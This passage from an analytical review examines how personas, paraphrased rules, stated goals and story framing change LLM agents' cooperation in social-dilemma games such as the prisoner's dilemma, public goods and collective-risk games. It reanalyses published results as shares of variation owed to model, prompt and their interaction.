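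However, the analysis can't compare the model with the persona. It uses one cooperation rate for each combination of model, language and payoff size, averaged over 40 games, ten for each persona pairing. Half the agents behind every rate are therefore cooperative and half are selfish. Because this mix never varies, the persona's share is zero by construction.

Each persona's cooperation rate can be calculated from the published figures. Because the two personas are equally common, one rate is half the persona effect above the average and the other is half the effect below it. At λ = 1, Claude and Qwen have the following rates.

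| Model | "You are cooperative" | "You are selfish" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 36% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 7% | 77% | 42% |
| Average | 30% | 56% | 43% |

Claude cooperates 48 points more than Qwen under the cooperative persona and 40 points less under the selfish one. The model's main effect accounts for less than 1% of the variation in these four rates, the persona's for 26%, and their interaction for 74%. The published analysis uses only the right-hand column, where the two models look almost identical.

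The bottom row also hides much of the persona's effect. Changing the persona moves Qwen by 70 points but the average by only 26, because Claude responds in the opposite direction. If Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replaces Claude, the changes almost cancel out. Gemini cooperates 98% of the time under the cooperative persona and 29% under the selfish one. Its average with Qwen is 52% under the cooperative persona and 53% under the selfish one, although the persona moves each model by about 70 points.

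The same calculation works for all ten payoff sizes. The shares below use rates averaged over the five languages, so language plays no part.

| Source of variation | Five models | All six models |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 28% | 21% |
| Persona | 11% | Less than 1% |
| Model and persona together | 37% | 59% |
| Payoff size, alone or with the other two | 25% | 19% |

With the persona left out, the model would account for 66% of the variation in the same five-model data. Adding the persona more than halves that share, but most of the reduction shifts to the interaction between model and persona. Adding the sixth model reduces the persona's own share almost to zero, even though that model follows the personas best. Its large positive persona effect offsets Qwen's large negative one, so the average effect across the six models is −3 points, although the averages for individual models range from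 −73 to +66.

For these models, predicting an agent's cooperation requires knowing both the model and the persona. A persona that raises cooperation in one model may lower it in another.

### Public goods in English and Vietnamese

The 2025 study by Huynh and colleagues includes a game in which the personas worked as intended. Three copies of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large played a public goods game for ten rounds, in English or Vietnamese. In each round, every player either contributed 10 units to the pool or kept them. The prompt told each player to maximize its own payoff and usually added the same kind of one-line persona.

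The pool's multiplier was 1.1, 2 or 2.9. Changing the multiplier alters the incentive, unlike changing the unit. A player who contributes 10 units loses 6.3, 3.3 or 0.3 units after getting back its share of the pool. Cooperation rose with the multiplier in all three models and both languages, as expected if the models respond to incentives.

Under the selfish persona, Claude contributed in about 2% of decisions, Mistral in about 1% and GPT-4o in none. Contributions varied far more under the cooperative persona. GPT-4o contributed much more in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral contributed about equally in both. The largest gap between the two languages was 29 points.

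Huynh and colleagues conclude that the models have biases that resist personality prompts, and they cite Claude's remaining 2% as an example. A difference of 2 points is weak evidence for this, especially since the averages come from eight runs for Claude and six for GPT-4o. More obviously, a one-line persona almost eliminated contributions by all three models, and with them nearly all the differences between models and languages. Selfish instructions had a similar levelling effect in the strategy-writing experiments.

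The contrast with Qwen and Grok fits both explanations for the reversed personas. The public goods prompt involves no police, so "cooperative" can only refer to the other players. It also states payoffs as gains, so larger numbers are better. But the two experiments used different models as well as different games, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered.

Cooperation was also generally higher in English than in Vietnamese. In the later prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano showed the same difference, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok cooperated more in Vietnamese, so the effect of language seems to depend on the model. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* also reports that language affected how stable cooperation was among GPT-4o agents, but it tested only that model, so it can't show whether others would respond the same way.

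The 2025 study attributes such differences to cultural values in the training text, but its main text and appendix contradict each other about the strategies that models used in the prisoner's dilemma. The main text reports that Arabic and Vietnamese prompts led to the most unconditional defection. The appendix reports that English prompts did, and that Vietnamese prompts produced the most unconditional cooperation, which it links to collectivist norms. A cultural explanation that can fit opposite results for the same language predicts little, and neither account rules out simpler causes, such as a difference in wording between the translations.

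## Rewording the rules compared with stating a goal

Whether rewording a prompt matters depends on what the new wording changes. A paraphrase keeps the same rules, and a new story changes the setting but not the payoffs. A stated goal specifies what the model should aim for.

The boundary between rewording the rules and stating a goal is not sharp. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives two prompts for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with identical payoffs and the same goal of maximizing one's own points. In one, the player chooses between "Cooperate" and "Defect", while in the other, the player chooses between cooperating "fairly" and exploiting the other person "for personal gain". A model could take the disapproval in the second version as a hint about how to behave.

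Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, varied the wording of the rules and the stated goal separately in one social dilemma, the collective-risk game. Rewording hardly changed most models' average contributions. Stating a goal cut two models' contributions almost to zero when contributing had no benefit, but had much less effect when the group faced a serious risk. Another model responded strongly to a paraphrase and hardly at all to the goal.

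### The collective-risk game

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and everyone then sees how much each player contributed. The target is 120 units, or an average of 2 per player per round. If the pool reaches the target, players keep whatever they didn't contribute. If it falls short, a single lottery for the whole group destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. Players never get their contributions back.

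If everyone pays the fair share, each player ends with 20 units. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, which is worth

40(1 − p)

on average. The two amounts are equal at p = 1/2. Below that, a group that cares only about average earnings does best by paying nothing, and above it by reaching exactly 120.

A player's best choice also depends on what the others do. When the other five pay 20 each and p is 0.9, a player earns 20 by matching them and an average of 4 by paying nothing. When p is 0.1, paying nothing earns an average of 36. If the others pay nothing, one player's 40 units can't reach the target, so contributing is a waste.

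At p = 0, a player who contributes x ends with 40 − x whether or not the group reaches the target, so there is no loss to prevent. The contribution doesn't help the others either, because this pool, unlike the one in a public goods game, never pays anything out. Neither fear of losing money nor concern for the group can therefore explain a contribution.

Huynh and colleagues had six copies of one model play together in ten games for each prompt and risk level. The original prompt used the terms "climate account" for the pool and "disaster" for the loss, and stated that the group "must" reach the target. It contained two hints at an equal split but no goal or persona for the players.

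With this prompt, four of the five models paid close to 20 units at every positive risk level, from 10% to 100%. The fifth, Grok 4.20, paid far more. In the original experiment with people, half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

### Paraphrases and neutral wording

Two paraphrases kept every rule and both hints. A third version, the neutral wording, replaced the loaded terms, so the climate account became "a shared account" and the target became a "threshold". A fourth kept the original text but deleted the hints. The table shows the average contribution per player over games at 10% and 90% risk. It leaves out Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which averaged 20.0 units with all five prompts.

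| Model | Original | First paraphrase | Second paraphrase | Neutral wording | Hints deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 20.9 | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 19.4 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.4 | 19.4 | 18.0 | 18.7 | 34.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 31.8 | 20.6 | 39.7 | 40.0 |

The paraphrases and the neutral wording changed contributions by at most 1 unit for every model except Grok. Grok's contributions fell by 14.5 units under the second paraphrase, which uses stiff, legalistic language ("irrecoverable", "forfeited in full"). The published tests don't show which phrase caused the drop.

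Players could still work out what the deleted hints had told them, since 120 units divided among six players and ten rounds is 2 units per player per round. Yet Qwen's contributions nearly doubled without the hints. All its groups reached the target, whereas none did in a repeat of the original prompt, but the players earned about half as much because they contributed far more than they needed to.

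Outcomes can also change greatly while the average barely moves, because a group that pays exactly its fair share would miss the target if it paid any less. Neutral wording lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's average by only half a unit, but the number of its groups that reached the target fell from 15 to 6 out of 20. Qwen agents typically paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which left the pool at 108. Under the first paraphrase, 57% of Qwen agents skipped the last payment, and under the second, all of them did.

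### A goal of maximizing one's own payoff

To test the effect of stating a goal, Huynh and colleagues kept the neutral wording and added an opening paragraph. Its central sentence is "The only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff." The next table gives average contributions at three risk levels. The difference between the neutral and goal columns shows the effect of the added paragraph.

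| Model | 0%, original | 0%, neutral | 0%, goal | 10%, neutral | 10%, goal | 90%, neutral | 90%, goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 21.2 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 19.4 | 7.7 | 19.4 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 18.9 | 6.4 | 18.6 | 10.1 |
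| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 39.4 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 38.7 |

At zero risk, all five models except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed under the original prompt, and removing the loaded terms changed little. When the models were told that only their own cash mattered, Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing, and Qwen contributed about a quarter as much as before, but Grok kept only 3.3 of its 40 units.

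When the prompt gave a target but no goal, most of these models probably took reaching the target as their goal, and the paragraph stating a goal gave them a different one. This would also explain why that paragraph had so little effect at 90% risk. At that risk, a player who wants to keep its money has good reason to reach the target, so the stated goal mostly agrees with the models' usual play. The small effect therefore doesn't show that the models ignored the goal.

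The 10% games are harder to interpret. Claude and Gemini went on paying the fair share when told to care only about their own payoff, although paying nothing and missing the target would have earned 36 units on average instead of 20. Caution could explain this. Economists often describe caution by a number γ, which is 0 for a player who cares only about average earnings and higher for a more cautious one. For γ below 1, such a player prefers a certain 20 units to a gamble on 40 when

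γ ≥ 1 − log₂(1/(1 − p)).

At a risk of 10%, paying is justified only if γ is at least 0.85, which Huynh and colleagues regard as strong risk aversion. At zero risk, no level of risk aversion would justify paying.

Only GPT-5.6 Luna, when given the goal, contributed little at 10% risk and the fair share at 90%. Qwen contributed about 10 units at 90% risk, and none of its groups reached the target, so its players gave up a quarter of their money and usually lost the rest.

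The averages in the table also allow a division of the variation between the model and the change of prompt.

| Prompts compared | Risk | Models included | Model's share | Prompt's share | Interaction's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and neutral | 0% | All five | Over 99% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Neutral and goal | 0% | All five | 80% | 14% | 7% |
| Neutral and goal | 0% | Without Grok | 28% | 54% | 19% |
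| Neutral and goal | 90% | All five | 95% | 1% | 4% |
| Neutral and goal | 90% | Without Grok | 58% | 11% | 31% |

At zero risk, the prompt's share rises from almost nothing when the rules are reworded to 14% when a goal is stated, and to 54% when Grok is also excluded. With the same five models and the same goal, the share is only 1% at a risk of 90%. (Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

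The added paragraph also told the models that they were in a paid experiment with no right or wrong answers, which may have contributed to the effect. Huynh and colleagues tried only one phrasing and no version with a group goal, so they can't tell whether the models responded to having an explicit goal or to that goal being selfish. The paragraph resembles the selfish attitude in the strategy-writing experiments, which also lowered cooperation. "Maximize your total points" is a weaker instruction and could have a smaller effect.

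### Correct answers and unchanged contributions

Huynh and colleagues tested whether the models contributed at low risk because they couldn't work out which choice paid better. They repeated the original prompt and questioned one player in each game in separate calls, so that the answers could not affect play. They asked the player which gave the higher average payoff, paying 2 units every round and reaching the target or paying nothing and missing it.

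Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84%. In the first half of the 10%-risk games, 97% of these three models' answers were that contributing nothing earned more. Although the answers changed with the risk, the players who gave them contributed about the same amount, averaging 20.1 units in the same games and 20.3 when the risk was 90%.

This rules out simple ignorance for these three models. It doesn't show that they acted against their own aims, because the original prompt never told them to maximize their payoff, and a very cautious player could give the same answers and still contribute. The question also set out the two outcomes to compare, while a request for a move does not. Qwen and Grok did much worse, with 33% and 46% of answers correct. Qwen picked contributing nothing as the better option in all 90 of its answers, including those at 90%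 risk, yet the Qwen players who were asked the question contributed 18 units every time.

The models were far more sensitive to the record of other players' moves. In another set of games, one agent played with five programmed partners that always contributed 0, 2 or 4 units. For every model except Grok, the type of partner accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while the risk and its interaction with partner type accounted for at most 5%. For a player that always made the most profitable choice, the risk would have accounted for half of the variation. The effect of changing the prompt in these games therefore depends on whether an experimenter changes the risk or the past moves.

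### Rewordings, hints and labels in other games

The largest test of rewording is in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026), which ran 41 open-weight models through six games. Most are social dilemmas, including a public goods game and a collective-risk game. One is a coordination game in which everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group, and nobody gains by slacking if all the others work hard.

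The researchers scored play from 0 (the best outcome for the group) to 1 (the outcome they expected from self-interested players). Changing the prompt's style shifted the score by 0.007, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.014, so they found no credible effect. They describe the change as surface wording, such as "Please make your decision now" instead of "Now make your decision", but the printed prompts differ more than that. One version names each game and lists its rules, while the other describes an "activity" in ordinary prose, which makes the small effect more impressive.

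However, that figure is an average over all models and games, so opposite reactions could cancel out, as they did with the one-line personas. For example, with neutral wording in the collective-risk game at zero risk, Claude contributed 2.9 units less and Grok 2.4 more, so the five-model average changed by only 0.02.

Kumar and colleagues did find a credible effect in the same games when they made a more substantial addition to the prompt, asking the models to reason about the other players' thinking. The score moved 0.035 towards the best group outcome, which is five times the effect of rewording but still small on a scale from 0 to 1. A tenfold increase in model size moved the score by 0.058.

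Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, varied hints of this kind in a game about choosing where to live. Their 225 agents, all running on one model, could move among nine neighbourhoods with room for 50 each. If ρ is the share of places occupied in an agent's neighbourhood, the agent's satisfaction is 2ρ when ρ is at most half and 1.5 − ρ above that. Satisfaction peaks at 1 when a neighbourhood is half full, so the total is highest with 25 agents in each.

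This is a social dilemma because satisfaction falls more slowly above half than below it. An agent can gain by moving from a slightly empty neighbourhood to a slightly crowded one, even if the move makes its old and new neighbours worse off. In one recorded move, an o1-mini agent gained 0.02 while total satisfaction fell by 1.44.

The first version of the prompt framed the move as an individual decision. The second told agents that other residents were also deciding and asked them to consider what those residents might do. The third also asked agents to plan for the long term and think about how others would react to them. The table gives each society's total satisfaction as a share of the maximum.

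| Model | Individual decision | Consider others' choices | Consider others' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 86% | 86% | 94% |
| o3-mini | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Li and colleagues call the models' tendencies intrinsic because they are stable across the prompts. That holds for five of the six models. The model accounts for 94% of the variation, the hints for 1%, and the interaction between the two for 6%, nearly all of it from o1-mini. The third prompt raised o1-mini's result by 8 points, about as much as giving its agents a shared message board did under the second prompt. The share of its moves that reduced total satisfaction without making the mover worse off fell from 21% under the first prompt to zero.

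Every version gave the formulas for both personal and collective reward without ranking them. The second and third also asked agents to consider both rewards when explaining a move, but no version told them to pursue only one. The experiment therefore shows that strategic hints had little effect on most of these models, but not how they would have responded to a clear goal.

Renaming the moves also changes the wording without changing the rules. The prompts in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* call cooperation "Blue" and defection "Yellow" and never name the game. The five small open-weight models still mostly cooperated more than people did. Gemma, for example, chose Blue in 93% of rounds with a fixed partner and 88% with changing partners.

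Neutral labels evidently didn't remove the high cooperation, but without a version that used the ordinary labels, we can't tell whether they reduced it. The printed prompt lists blue, the cooperative option, first, so a model that always picked the first option would look like a perfect cooperator. Option order had a large effect on one model in Bin Tareaf's tests. The models were also told to maximize their own points, but cooperation can serve that goal in a repeated game.

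*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) is a clear exception to the pattern of small wording effects. It tests two social dilemmas in which the prompt contains a prefilled suggested answer. The suggestion shifted the models' choices, and its wording mattered more than which model was playing. Permission-style wording weakened the suggestion's effect, while instruction-style wording strengthened it. Because permission and instruction mean different things, switching between them is closer to giving a new instruction than to paraphrasing the rules.

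### The story around a task

Wang and colleagues found that a story can strongly affect what an agent does even when the available actions stay the same. They ran 1,890 sessions of games about an outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft, using three models, and measured how often an agent read documents, talked to characters or ran tests. The story accounted for 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in these actions as the persona did. In one comparison, talking made up 29% of actions in the outbreak, 18% in the theft and 6% in the computer fault. The persona mattered slightly more than the story only for a fourth type of action, movement between locations, and only with Llama.

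These tasks are not social dilemmas, because a single agent investigates and no choice benefits it at a group's expense. The personas also described learning styles, such as careful reading or quick intuition, which are much less opposed than "selfish" and "cooperative". We therefore can't infer from the ratio of 31 to 1 how a story would compare with a selfish persona in a public goods game. In the one public goods comparison of this kind, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' community-project story reduced free-riding by o1-mini but hardly affected Llama.

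Wang and colleagues also analyzed each model separately, so their ratios compare the story with the persona and leave out differences between models. But the stories affected all three models in the same way. Each model read the most in the computer fault story, talked the most in the outbreak story and tested the most in the theft story, whereas the direction of the one-line personas' effects depended on the model.

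A persona affected behaviour more consistently across stories when it named a concrete action. The collaborative persona originally preferred "conversation" and "discussion". When Wang and colleagues replaced those words with abstract language about shared understanding, the correlation between GPT-4o's behaviour in different stories fell from 0.22 to 0.01. This fits the earlier finding that responders in the ultimatum game followed a persona more predictably when it specified what to do with the offer.

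The story still affected GPT-4o's actions even under direct orders. Wang and colleagues told the model to devote at least 60% of its actions to reading, talking or testing. The required action became more common in eight of the nine combinations of order and story, but its share differed by 17 to 27 percentage points between stories.
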